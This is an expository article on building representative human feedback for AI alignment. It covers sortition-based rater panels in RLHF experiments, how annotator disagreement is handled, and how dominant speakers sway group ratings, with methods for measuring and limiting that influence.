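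Real pools rarely allow every volunteer an equal chance of selection. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* compares LEXIMIN with an older algorithm, LEGACY, on data from ten assemblies in Europe and North America. In nine of them, LEGACY gave some volunteers almost no chance, and people with certain combinations of traits were more likely to be affected. Under LEXIMIN, the volunteer least likely to be chosen had between 26% and 65% of the ideal chance k/n, depending on the assembly, with a median of 49%.

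LEXIMIN relies on people describing themselves honestly. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains that someone who guesses which traits are scarce can claim to have them and raise their chance of selection up to 100%. An alternative, Minimax, keeps the highest chance any person has as low as possible, but often leaves many people with no chance. Lying seems a greater danger in paid annotation than in a citizens' assembly, because annotators who want the work have an obvious reason to claim a scarce trait.

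*Maximally Random Sortition* raises a different objection. Many different lotteries can give individuals the same chances, so details of the software determine which people serve together. The paper proposes using the most random lottery that the quotas allow, which leaves no such choice to the programmer. The drawback is that, if only the quotas restrict the lottery, the most random one gives all 17 panels in the example above the same chance, and the older graduate's chance of being selected is back to 6%.

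Participants may also want to see that the draw isn't rigged. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021) favour a uniform lottery because people can watch it happen. In the example, the organisers could publish a list of 20 numbered lines, with the rare pair on four lines and each of the other 16 panels on one, and draw a number in public. This gives the same chances as LEXIMIN.

*Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) notes that panellists often drop out on or around the first day, which can upset the quotas or leave the panel too small. Organisers will handle this better if they have already named reserves with similar traits, rather than phoning whoever is free.

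### Sortition applied to RLHF

AI developers usually already have a pool of annotators who have rated replies. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used LEXIMIN to draw a panel from the 1,394 raters in PRISM. They set quotas to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, and allowed each share to be off by up to a tenth of its value. The largest panel that met all these quotas had 145 members, which excluded about nine in ten raters.

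The researchers trained models in two ways. The Hard Panel method uses only the comparisons from one panel that the lottery draws. The Soft Panel method keeps everyone's comparisons but weights each rater by πᵢ, their chance of being on a panel:

Soft Panel loss = (1/k) × Σ πᵢ × Lᵢ

Lᵢ is the average training penalty over rater i's comparisons, and k is the panel size. The researchers also trained one model on all the PRISM data and another on US-Rep, a subset that PRISM's creators marked as representative of the US.

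They used direct preference optimization on Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and gave every version the same number of training updates. To judge the results, they had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, write 40 questions for each of the 75 clauses in the constitution from Collective Constitutional AI. GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers to all 3,000 questions five times, by how well they fitted the relevant clause. In the table, a model gets four points for each first place and none for each last place.

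| Training data, 8-billion-parameter model | Raters | Comparisons | Average points (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| US-Rep | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394, weighted | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All of PRISM | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | None | None | 1.49 |

The order was the same at all three sizes. At the largest size, the model trained on all of PRISM lost to the Hard Panel model in 61.8% of direct comparisons and to the Soft Panel model in 52.0%.

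Sana and colleagues conclude that representative panels bring a model closer to the values of a representative public. The results are consistent with this, but representativeness doesn't easily explain the gap between the two panel methods. They prove that the Soft Panel loss equals the average Hard Panel loss over all the panels that the lottery could draw. Both methods therefore target the same demographic balance, yet one beat chance by almost twelve percentage points and the other by only two.

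One possible reason is that the researchers drew only one panel, and its 145 members may happen to agree with the constitution more than most panels would. The confidence intervals don't cover this, because they reflect variation between the judge's rankings, not between panels. Training on ten different panels would show how much the result depends on who is drawn. Repetition may also matter, because with a tenth of the data and the same number of updates, training used each Hard Panel comparison about 20 times, compared with twice for the full dataset. When the researchers cut the Hard Panel model's training from 3,538 updates to 2,200, so that it changed about as much as the model trained on the full dataset, the order stayed the same, but training still used each comparison about 12 times.

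Some of the Soft Panel's small advantage may also come from limiting the influence of raters who made many comparisons, rather than from demographics. The method averages each rater's comparisons, so these raters count no more than others, whereas the paper describes the full dataset as unweighted.

Only 56 of the panel's 145 members lived in the US, although the full panel matched the country on the seven traits. A mostly foreign panel seems unlikely to represent American values better than PRISM's own US subset, which is another reason to suspect that something besides representation affected the results. No person checked GPT-5.2's rankings. The method borrows from citizens' assemblies, but the panel members never met, so the experiment can't show what a representative group would say after a discussion.

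### Whose ratings, and what happens to disagreement

Whose views reach the model depends on both who the raters are and how the developer handles their disagreements. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied both in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people from the US and Germany, each of whom rated five replies to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 replies, with about three raters per reply. Raters of the same reply disagreed in 85.3% of cases.

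Some of the disagreement was between demographic groups. Men had 18% lower odds than women of rating a reply toxic (an odds ratio of 0.82), which the paper describes as rating replies 18% less toxic. If women called half of the replies toxic, men would call about 45% toxic. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a better rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants.

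The researchers then trained seven models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini, another OpenAI model, scored the results. Models trained on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower on toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' feedback scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' feedback scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Each reply was scored yes or no for emotional awareness, so these two differences amount to about five replies in every hundred.

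The experiment shows that the choice of raters changes the model, but not that developers should prefer feedback from white liberals. Whether the change is an improvement depends on whose judgement counts, and here the judge was a language model, GPT-4o-mini. Black and conservative participants had judged the same replies to be more emotionally aware, so models that learned from them may have met their standard but not GPT-4o-mini's.

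The treatment of disagreement had larger effects on toxicity:

| What the training data kept | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting, which Ali and colleagues take as a sign that disagreement carries useful information. Part of the difference could come from the amount of data, since keeping everything provides 5,475 toxicity ratings, while majority voting leaves one label for each of the 1,761 replies and requiring full agreement leaves roughly 260 replies. Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority voting because it also leaves one label per reply. It did almost as well as keeping every rating, which supports the researchers' interpretation.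 If two raters call a reply harmless and a third calls it very toxic, an average retains some of the third person's objection, while a majority vote discards it.

Too coarse a rating scale causes a similar loss. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five-point ratings, but by 0.198 when the researchers reduced the same ratings to two categories. They did not ask anyone to rate on a two-point scale.

The sample and the prompts limit how far these results generalise. Only 19% of participants were conservative or rather conservative, 4% were over 60, and 44% were between 18 and 30. All the prompts concerned gender. Two experts checked the automated scores on 50 replies and agreed with them 85% of the time. If the scoring errors favour one side, they could be larger than the differences between groups.

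### How random groups scatter a minority

A representative sample can still produce unrepresentative discussions. Suppose 15% of participants belong to a minority, and the organisers divide everyone into random groups of six. The chances for any one group are:

P(no minority member) = 0.85⁶ ≈ 38%

P(exactly one) = 6 × 0.15 × 0.85⁵ ≈ 40%

Only about 22% of groups have two or more minority members. In a project with 20 groups, seven or eight would discuss the question without anyone from the minority, and eight would have one minority member, who might have to explain and defend a position against five others. About 44% of minority members would be the only one in their group.

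The damage is worst if each group reports one answer. Suppose the minority all prefer reply B, everyone else prefers A, and nobody changes their mind. The minority makes up at least four of the six members in about 0.6% of groups, and exactly three in another 4%. Even if coin tosses settle the ties, fewer than 3% of groups report B, although 15% of people prefer it and private ratings would have recorded that share.

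Larger groups are more likely to include a minority member, but the chance rises slowly with size. With 12 people, 14% of groups still have no minority member, and it takes 19 people to bring that below 5%. Groups that large leave each person little time to speak.

Organisers can also place people deliberately. With 120 participants, 18 of them from the minority, they could put two minority members in each of nine groups. Nobody from the minority would then be alone, but 11 groups would have no minority member, compared with seven or eight under random assignment. Pairs seem better for giving minority members a fair chance to make their case. To let as many groups as possible hear from them, organisers should instead place one in each of 18 groups, although each would then be the only minority member in the group.

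### Mixed groups and groups of similar people

The argument for mixed groups is that people hear objections nobody on their own side would raise. If a mixed group still supports a principle after discussing it, the principle has been tested against at least some opposition. Like-minded groups can also become more extreme, as the liberal and conservative groups in Colorado did.

Supporters of grouping similar people together reply that mixed discussion often settles on a middle position and drops whatever matters only to a few. Yang and Bachmann draw on the political theorists Nancy Fraser and Jane Mansbridge, who argue that marginalised people need places to work out their views among themselves before they discuss them with everyone else. People will probably present an argument better to sceptics if they have first tested it on sympathetic listeners.

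Organisers also have to decide what "similar" means. In the study by Ali and colleagues, agreement on toxicity within each demographic group ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Putting six women or six conservatives together therefore doesn't make a like-minded group. Grouping them may still help if they share experiences that others would question.

In Winterthur, the organisers grouped people by opinion. Participants first voted online on 56 arts projects. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, reduced each person's votes to a point on a two-dimensional map, which the organisers cut into six slices, like a pizza, with about the same number of people in each. The result is easy to understand, but the method ignores distance from the centre, so people with middling views may be placed in a slice almost by chance. Participants met first in these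 like-minded groups and then in mixed ones. In both rounds, each group picked and ranked five projects.

Afterwards, 76% of participants agreed that the similar groups' decisions reflected their preferences, compared with 55% for the mixed groups. More people also found it easy to decide in similar groups (83%) than in mixed groups (65%). The percentages are consistent with 29 respondents, which would make the first comparison 22 people to 16.

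This is not evidence that similar groups produce better data, because people who already agree will usually like what they decide together. If six people who prefer blunt chatbots meet, all six will say that the label reflects their preferences, but the label won't show what anyone else prefers. The order of the rounds may also have affected the results, because every participant did the round in similar groups first and could have been tired, or have run out of easy choices, by the second.

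A comparison with the earlier votes points the other way. Projects with more individual votes received more points from the mixed groups (p = 0.0005), but the relationship was not statistically significant for the similar groups (p = 0.09). Yang and Bachmann suggest that mixed groups struggled to agree and resorted to voting with sticky notes. If so, the mixed groups' answers were closer to those of the whole panel because they had deliberated less, and a developer could have obtained much the same result from separate ratings at lower cost. Similar groups added seven projects that voting alone would not have funded, and mixed groups added three. These additions could count as distortions or as good ideas rescued, depending on what the organisers wanted from the discussion.

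Group decisions matched younger participants' earlier votes better in the round with similar groups, while for older participants and men the match tended to be better in the round with mixed groups. Only the result for younger participants was statistically significant (p = 0.047), and with five subgroups tested, one such result could easily be due to chance.

A project with enough participants could settle some of this by starting half of them in groups of similar people and half in mixed groups, and collecting private ratings before the first round and after each one.

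## How vocal participants change a group's answer, and how to measure it

In almost any group, some people talk much more than others. This affects the data only if it changes the others' answers, which can happen in several ways.

### How extra talk turns into influence

The first proposal in a discussion can act as an anchor, keeping later judgements close to it even if it was arbitrary. For example, if a group is rating a chatbot's reply and someone opens with "I'd give this a 6", a 3 starts to seem harsh to the others. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974, in people who estimated a quantity after seeing an arbitrary number. *Anchored Sequential Deliberation* (Tu and Goel, 2026) cites later research in which a manipulated listing price biased even expert estate agents, and mathematical models in which a group's conclusion resembles the first speakers'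 preferences even though everyone is rational.

Repetition can make an opinion look more common than it is. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) found in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* that people who heard one group member repeat an opinion thought it was more widespread than did people who heard it once. Listeners may remember the opinion but forget that it always came from the same person, and then go along with what they wrongly believe is the majority view.

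Discussion also favours facts that everybody already knows. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it. In a group of six, a fact that all of them know will come up about 88% of the time (1 − 0.7⁶), compared with 30% for a fact that only one of them knows. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four to choose a student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups picked the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information about that candidate's advantages among the members, only about 18% did. A vocal participant can make this worse by using up time that someone else might have used to mention a fact only they knew.

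People who disagree may say nothing. *Race, Voice, and Authority in Discussion Groups* (2025) cites survey research in which Black respondents were more likely to give answers close to average white opinion when a white interviewer questioned them in person. In a group, one dissenter's silence makes the next dissenter feel more alone, so three people who privately dislike a reply may each assume they are the only one.

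The same words can carry more weight when they come from someone with higher status. In an appendix, *The Effects of Racial Diversity in Citizen Decision-Making Bodies* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which people were more likely to attribute a speaker's persuasiveness to the quality of the arguments when the speaker had a high-status job. This makes dominance harder to detect, because participants who gave way to status may sincerely report that good reasons convinced them.

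### Six people and one talkative member

Six people privately score a chatbot's reply on a 7-point scale, where 7 is best. Their scores are 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 6, with a mean of 3.17, and only one is above the midpoint of 4. They then discuss the reply. The person who gave it a 6 says half the words, and the others say a tenth each.

If each person's influence equals their speaking share, the view that the group hears is:

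Talk-weighted view = 0.5 × 6 + 0.1 × (2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 3) = 4.3

This is above the midpoint, although five of the six people are below it. The sixth person could speak less than half of the words, about 41%, and still have this effect if the others shared the rest equally.

Now suppose everyone moves halfway from their own score to the talk-weighted view of 4.3. The two 2s become 3.15, the three 3s become 3.65, and the 6 becomes 5.15, so the mean of the private ratings rises from 3.17 to 3.73. If all six people had spoken equally, the talk-weighted view would have been 3.17, and moving halfway to it would have left the mean unchanged.

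This is one step of the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990:

New score = s × (weighted mean of the group's current scores) + (1 − s) × own original score

Here s is how open a person is to influence (0.5 in the example), and the weights are the speaking shares. More rounds of talk would change nothing in this case, because the talk-weighted view stays at 4.3 and everyone remains attached to their starting score.

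The result is different if people forget their original scores and move halfway from their current scores in each round. After three rounds, the scores are about 4.01 for the two lowest raters, 4.14 for the next three and 4.51 for the talkative one. A developer who counts any score above 4 as approval would have recorded one approval out of six before the discussion and six out of six after it.

The people who talk most in a group may not have the most influence. The others may stop listening to someone who goes on too long, or a quiet member may change everyone's mind with one sentence. Whether influence increases with speaking share therefore has to be tested rather than assumed.

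### When the first draft is the anchor

An anchor can also keep influencing a group after the person who set it has left. Fain and colleagues proposed a method called sequential deliberation in 2017. Organisers draw two people at random, show them the current draft and ask them to negotiate a revision. If the two can't agree, the current draft stands. The result then goes to another random pair. A developer could use this method to revise a constitution without bringing everyone together.

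Tu and Goel add anchoring to this procedure. Their example is a research lab where a professor writes the first version of a rule and pairs of students revise it. Large edits take effort and may feel confrontational, so the students ask for smaller changes than they really want. If the possible drafts lie on a line, and the pair's ideal drafts are U and V, then:

New draft = (1 − λ) × median(U, V, current draft) + λ × current draft

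The median is the middle of the three values, and λ measures the strength of anchoring, from 0 (none) to just below 1. If both people want to move the draft in the same direction, it moves towards whichever wants the smaller change. If they want to move it in opposite directions, it does not move.

Suppose the current draft reflects the view of the person who gave a 6, and the next pair would prefer 2 and 3. Without anchoring, they move the draft to 3. If λ is 0.8, they move it only to 5.4.

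Tu and Goel prove that strong anchoring makes the influence of the first draft last longer. They measure how far the likely outcomes are from their long-run pattern. Without anchoring, this distance falls to 1% of the length of the scale within 7 rounds, whatever the first draft was. With λ at 0.8, their formulas imply that this takes between 18 and 44 rounds for the worst first draft.

But anchoring also has an advantage if the process goes on long enough, because each pair moves the draft only a little and no single pair can move it to an extreme. When people's ideal drafts are spread evenly along the line and there is no anchoring, the average distance between people and the long-run outcome is about 14% greater than the minimum possible. With λ at 0.8, it is less than 2% greater. This improvement isn't guaranteed for every population, since in the worst case the distance is about 21%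 greater than the minimum whatever the value of λ.

These results come from proofs and simulations, and nobody has yet tested them on people revising a real document. The model also gives everyone the same chance of taking part in each round, so a vocal participant can gain an advantage only by writing the first draft. Still, few projects will run 18 rounds of revision, so the choice of first draft matters. Organisers could start from the median of the private ratings, which is 3 in the six-person example. They could also give several groups different first drafts and check whether the groups reach the same result.

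### Evidence that status and position matter

Some of the strongest evidence that one person can change a group's answer comes from discussion leaders. *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2006) studied a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe whose organisers randomly assigned leaders to meetings. In many cases, who led a meeting accounted for over a third of the variation in what the meetings concluded. Because the assignment was random, leaders couldn't have chosen groups that already agreed with them. But leaders have a formal role, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary participant who talks a lot has the same influence.

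Mock juries come closer to ordinary discussion. Between 1999 and 2001, researchers recruited people in Phoenix, Arizona, and randomly assigned them to groups of six. Each group decided how severely to punish a company that had injured someone. Participants recorded a private preference, discussed the case for up to 30 minutes and had to reach a unanimous verdict. They then recorded another private preference and discussed the case again, using dollar amounts in one round and a severity scale from 0 to 8 in the other.

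Karpowitz and colleagues analysed 2,694 of these people, in 449 juries. People of colour tended to favour harsher punishment. Both white jurors and jurors of colour privately preferred harsher punishments after discussing the case with more people of colour, but the juries' verdicts were no harsher, partly because people of colour were usually a small minority. In the Journal of Politics blog's *Is diversifying groups enough for minority views to shape decisions?*, the researchers add that jurors far from their group's view had less influence on the verdict, and that this disadvantage was about 50% larger for jurors of colour than for white jurors.

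A dataset containing only the verdicts would therefore show no sign that the minority had changed anyone's mind.

*A Comment on "The Effects of Racial Diversity in Citizen Decision-Making Bodies"* (Kim, Yang and Kim, 2024) reproduced the main results by rerunning the analysis. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but it can't show whether new juries would behave the same way. About 85% of the participants were white, so the original study provides little evidence about groups in which people of colour are the majority. Karpowitz and colleagues checked the random assignment by simulating it 500 times. The real juries resembled the simulated ones in everything except gender.

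*Race, Voice, and Authority in Discussion Groups* used transcripts of the same experiment to look at who spoke. People of colour spoke fewer words than white participants, mentioned their own preferred punishment less often, and were less likely to speak at pivotal moments. These gaps remained after the researchers accounted for education, income and the participants' preferences. Groups also paid more attention to the preferences of members who disagreed with them when those members were white.

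Putting a second person of colour in the group did not reduce the gap in participation. This weakens the case for placing minority members in pairs to get them to speak more. Pairing might still help in other ways, such as by making it easier to hold on to an opinion in private. The researchers had too few groups with three or more people of colour to tell whether larger numbers would help.

A group's decision rule can matter as much as who is present. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker varied the number of women and the decision rule in 94 groups of five. Women spoke less than men when they were in the minority and the group decided by majority vote. The gap disappeared when a group with few women had to be unanimous, or when a group with many women decided by majority. This is probably because unanimity gives a lone woman a veto,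 so the others need to hear from her, whereas a majority can outvote her. But the Phoenix juries also had to be unanimous, and people of colour still spoke less, so organisers can't assume that a rule that helped one group will help another.

### Influence without any talking

Studies of numerical estimates remove speech altogether, which makes it easier to see what happens when people merely learn each other's answers.

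In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students factual questions, such as the population density of Switzerland. Each student gave five estimates for every question, and some could see the other estimates or their average between rounds. Their answers became more alike and they grew more confident, but the group's average did not reliably become more accurate. An organiser who saw only the final estimates might have mistaken their similarity for evidence that they were right.

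Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found a more favourable result in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, an online experiment with 1,360 people. When everyone had the same number of connections, exchanging estimates made the group's average more accurate. People with better estimates tended to revise them less, so the others' estimates moved closer to the truth. When everyone was connected to one central person, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not this made the average more accurate.

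The central person is a reasonable proxy for a vocal participant, because everyone hears from them and little from anyone else. The comparison suggests that influence does little harm if it is spread evenly. But the questions had right answers. When a group is deciding how blunt a chatbot should be, the most stubborn member may have the strongest feelings but no better information than anyone else.

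### Evidence of little domination

*Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,601 pairings of a group with an issue from 21 Deliberative Polls. It found no regular or strong tendency for groups to move towards the opinions of their more advantaged members.

Shaping Our Future, an online Deliberative Poll of young Americans in May 2021, shows that some people can talk more than others without getting their way. Participants discussed eight proposals over two days, in groups of about ten. Allowing for race and education, men spoke 34% longer than women on the first day and 54% longer on the second. White participants spoke 22% longer than others on the first day and 27% longer on the second. Of the 589 people who completed the first day, 61 never spoke.

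Yet opinions didn't consistently follow the advantaged members. Depending on whether "advantaged" meant male, white, more educated or some combination, groups moved towards the advantaged members' original view in 48% to 58% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The upper end of this range could reflect a small effect, but one far smaller than the leader effects in São Tomé.

The same data can be used to test the influence of vocal participants more directly, by comparing each person's opinion with that of the most expressive quarter of the group. The gap between them had a direct, statistically significant effect for only two of the eight proposals. On ranked-choice voting, people moved towards the expressive members. On whether a climate programme should give priority to vulnerable communities, a larger gap was associated with lower support. People's opinions before the discussion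 were the most consistent predictor of their opinions afterwards, which fits the Friedkin-Johnsen model better than the version in which people forget their initial opinions.

The participants came mostly from 35 colleges and were not a representative sample, so other groups may be easier to sway. Another Deliberative Poll, in Tanzania, used a nationally representative sample of voters, who discussed how to spend natural gas revenue. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues found that the discussion changed opinions, but found no sign that facilitators or other group members had biased the results.

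These findings are compatible with the jury results, because Deliberative Polls record private opinions, while minority jurors lost most of their influence over the agreed verdict. Poll participants also read briefing materials and question experts, so they don't hear only from the loudest member of their group. Vocal participants therefore seem less of a concern when a project collects private ratings after a well-structured discussion than when it records one agreed answer.

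### Measuring participation

An audit of a group should start with each person's share of the words or minutes spoken, which organisers can summarise with the Gini index. For the six-person example, the formula that Showers and colleagues used for health-policy discussions gives 0.40, while the usual formula, which lacks their correction for small groups, gives 0.33. The correction makes the maximum 1 for a group of any size. Without it, the maximum for a group of six is 0.83. Organisers can use either formula, but they should say which one they used and shouldn't compare values from one with values from the other.

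The corrected Gini index depends on the whole group, so it can change a lot even if the most talkative person speaks for about the same share of the time. In *Quantitative Measures of Equity in Small Groups*, Archibeque, Genz and colleagues (2017) timed how long people spoke in two groups of four students. One student, Justin, was in both groups and spoke for 35% of the session in one and 38% in the other. With the instructors left out, the index is 0.33 for the first group and 0.62 for the second, mainly because two of the other students in the second group spoke for only 4% and 5% of the session.

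Totals also hide changes during a session. Jessica, one of those two quiet students, spoke less and less. Archibeque and colleagues therefore divided their recordings into periods of about 100 seconds and compared neighbouring periods. An organiser could more simply calculate speaking shares for each third of the session. If someone speaks half the words in the first third and the same share as everyone else afterwards, the main worry is anchoring.

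*Race, Voice, and Authority in Discussion Groups* offers several measures that come closer to influence. For each participant, the researchers counted:

- words spoken
- how near the start and the end of the discussion the person spoke
- how often the person mentioned their own preferred punishment
- how often other members, including the elected foreperson, mentioned it

The last of these measures uptake, the researchers' term for whether the group takes a member's preference into account. The more often a jury mentioned a preference, the more closely that preference was linked to its final decision. This may overstate how much mentions matter, because a group that is settling on $500,000 will naturally keep repeating that figure. The count also doesn't distinguish mentions that support a preference from those that object to it.

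These measures require knowing who said what. The researchers had usable transcripts for 407 juries, or 2,442 people, but the tapes had no speaker labels. Only 767 people were in groups where the team could match at least 80% of the words to a speaker. Giving each participant a separate microphone, or using a video platform that records each person on a separate track, would avoid most of the work of matching words to speakers.

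| Measure | In the six-person example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking share | 50% for one person, 10% for each of the others | Whether anybody listened |
| Gini index, corrected | 0.40 | Whether the talkative person disagreed with the others |
| Talk-weighted view minus plain mean | 4.30 − 3.17 = 1.13 | Whether the others moved towards it |
| Change in mean private rating | 3.73 − 3.17 = 0.57 | Why they moved |

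The third measure deserves wider use. If the person who speaks half the words rates the reply a 3, as most of the group does, the Gini index is still 0.40, but the discussion can do little to distort the answer.

### Measuring influence

To find out whether people follow the most talkative members, organisers need to compare how much each participant's rating changed with what the others thought and how much they spoke. A regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once, can do this:

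Change = a + b × P + c × (T − P) + d × own first rating

P is the plain mean of the other members' first ratings, and T is the mean of those ratings weighted by speaking share. In the example, for a member who rated the reply 2, the others' ratings are 2, 3, 3, 3 and 6. P is 3.4 and T is about 4.56, so the gap T − P is about 1.16.

The coefficient b measures how far people move towards the rest of the group when everyone counts equally. The coefficient c shows whether people who talk more have more influence. If c is zero, people follow the others regardless of who spoke most. If c equals b, each person's influence is proportional to their speaking share, as in the worked example, where both coefficients are 0.45 for the five quieter members. A negative c would mean that people resist the talkative members.

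One group is far too few for this. Members of a group hear the same discussion, so their changes aren't independent. If the changes within a group have a correlation of 0.2, then 20 groups of six provide about as much information as 60 independent people, and an analysis that ignores this will make the results look more certain than they are. The groups must also differ in T − P. If the talkative members always agree with everyone else, the data can't show whether people would have followed them in a disagreement.

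#### What the comparison needs

The regression works only if the organisers assign people to groups at random. When people choose their own groups, friends and colleagues end up together. Their ratings may then move in the same direction because they read the same news, even if they have no effect on each other.

Researchers also need private ratings of the same item on the same scale before and after the discussion. The Phoenix experiment switched between dollars and severity ratings, so the researchers could compare juries but couldn't simply subtract a juror's first answer from the second. Asking people afterwards how much they changed their minds is a poor substitute, because they may not remember or may not want to admit it.

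A control group should rate the item, spend the same amount of time on the same reading material without discussion, and then rate it again. Ratings change even if nobody talks, as the repeated items in PRISM showed. Someone who gives an unusually high score by chance will tend to give a lower one next time, which can look like giving in to the group. If the mean rises by 0.57 in the discussion groups and by 0.20 in the control group, the discussion accounts for only 0.37.

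Organisers can also use this control group to check the regression. They can sort its members into imaginary groups of six, assign them speaking shares from real groups, and run the same analysis. Since these people never met, b and c should be close to zero, and if they aren't, something is wrong with the method.

Random assignment to groups still doesn't control how much each person talks. People may speak more because they know more, care more or have noticed that the others are starting to agree with them. To isolate the effect of speaking share, organisers would have to control it, for example by letting half of the groups talk freely and giving everyone in the other half equal time. In the six-person example, free discussion would produce a mean of 3.73 and equal time would leave it at 3.17. The experiment would measure the difference in real groups, which could be much smaller.

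### Telling dominance from better information

If the audit shows that groups follow their most talkative members, the organisers still have to find out why. The person who gave the reply a 6 may have noticed something the other five missed, such as a correct warning about a dangerous combination of medicines.

Organisers can rarely tell from transcripts alone whether vocal participants sway a group by talking more or by giving more reasons, because people who do one tend to do the other. In Shaping Our Future, the correlation between speaking time and the number of arguments someone made was about 0.95. A regression can't reliably separate the effects of two variables that are so closely correlated, so organisers need an experiment.

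Organisers can test the arguments separately from the speaker by listing every argument from the discussion once, without names, and showing the list to new people who have already rated the reply. If these readers then raise their ratings by about 0.37 more than people who read nothing, the arguments alone can explain the change in the discussion groups. If their ratings barely change, repetition, status or confidence may explain much of the groups' change.

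But a small change among readers wouldn't prove that vocal participants dominated. Conversation also worked better than written arguments in the Cicero experiment, so some of the difference between listeners and readers may come from better explanations.

A second option is for the organisers to give one randomly chosen member of each group a true and relevant fact, such as that the reply recommends the wrong dose. They then compare groups where the informed person is talkative with groups where that person is quiet, judging talkativeness by an earlier session on another topic. If the group's rating drops no matter who mentions the fact, the information is causing the drop. If it drops only when a talkative person has the fact, the group is losing what its quieter members know. If talkative people move the group just as far without the fact, that suggests dominance.

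Measuring the effect of status requires a different test, in which different speakers make the same argument. Beauvais (2021), in *Discursive Inequity and the Internal Exclusion of Women Speakers*, found that identical arguments carried less authority when they came from a character who seemed to be a woman than from one who seemed to be a man. Better reasoning can't explain the difference, since the words were the same. A developer could run a similar comparison in a written exchange by attributing a comment to a doctor for some participants and leaving it unnamed for others. The comparison measures dominance better if the comment concerns something like tone, where medical training doesn't help, because a doctor's opinion on medicine is reasonable evidence.

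Organisers without the budget for any of this can include a few items with known answers. If groups regularly adopt a talkative member's wrong answer about a dose or date, their answers to questions of taste are somewhat suspect too. Organisers can also ask for private ratings again a week later. People who learned something from the discussion will probably keep their new scores, while those who only went along with the group have less reason to do so once the others are gone.

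## Facilitating a discussion with people, software or a language model

A facilitator can limit the influence of vocal participants, but can also become a vocal participant. Some of the most useful protections are rules about the order of steps, which a group can follow with pens, paper and a clock.

### Rules that need no technology

Suppose six people have to rate a chatbot's reply about a medicine. They start by privately writing down a score and their reasons. This gives the organisers pre-discussion ratings and ensures that everyone has formed a view before the first speaker can anchor it. Writing also saves ideas that people would forget while waiting to speak. *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) found that people brainstorming together produced fewer ideas than the same number working alone, largely because only one could talk at a time.

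Everyone then speaks once, for up to a minute, and nobody replies until the round is over. The organisers draw the order at random for each item so that the same person doesn't always speak first.

In this round, people offer facts and objections but keep their scores to themselves. *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2010) found that people who learned the others' preferences at the start paid less attention to the information that followed, and made worse decisions as a result. Organisers can ask everyone, including those who liked the reply, to name its most serious problem. A dissenter can then speak without having to oppose a proposal that three others have already backed. People argue for particular scores only after this round, and then rate the reply again in private.

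Each reply takes 14 minutes: two for writing, six for the round, five for open discussion and one for the final rating. The group can therefore rate four replies in an hour. A drawback of equal turns is that someone with nothing to add gets the same minute as the one person who knows about drug interactions, though that person has more time to speak in the open discussion.

### The nominal group technique

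André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven turned rules like these into a formal procedure around 1970. They called it the nominal group technique because members spend part of the session working silently side by side, and are then a group in name only. People drafting principles for a constitution could use it like this:

1. Everyone silently writes down possible principles.
2. The facilitator goes round the table, takes one idea from each person and adds it to a shared list. This continues until nobody has any left.
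3. The group discusses each idea in turn, mainly to make sure that everybody understands it.
4. Each person privately ranks their five favourites, and the facilitator adds up the points.

Taking one idea at a time stops a confident person from presenting ten principles before anyone else has offered one, but that person can still supply much of the list. If one member brings ten ideas and the other five bring two each, half of the 20 ideas come from one person. The private ranking matters more, because it gives everyone the same number of points to award.

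Van de Ven and Delbecq (1974) tested the nominal group technique in a trial with 60 groups, reported in *The Effectiveness of Nominal, Delphi, and Interacting Group Decision Making Processes*. Nominal groups produced more ideas than groups that simply talked, and their members were the most satisfied. This is a good reason to use the technique for drafting principles, where missing an idea matters. It is weaker evidence for using the technique to rate replies, because the researchers counted ideas and didn't measure whether the groups chose well among them.

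### The Delphi method

In the Delphi method, participants never meet. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed it in the 1950s to combine experts' forecasts. Each person answers a questionnaire alone. The organisers then send everyone an anonymous summary, usually the median answer, the spread of answers and some of the reasons given, and each person can revise their answer. The organisers repeat these steps until the answers stop changing or they have completed the planned rounds.

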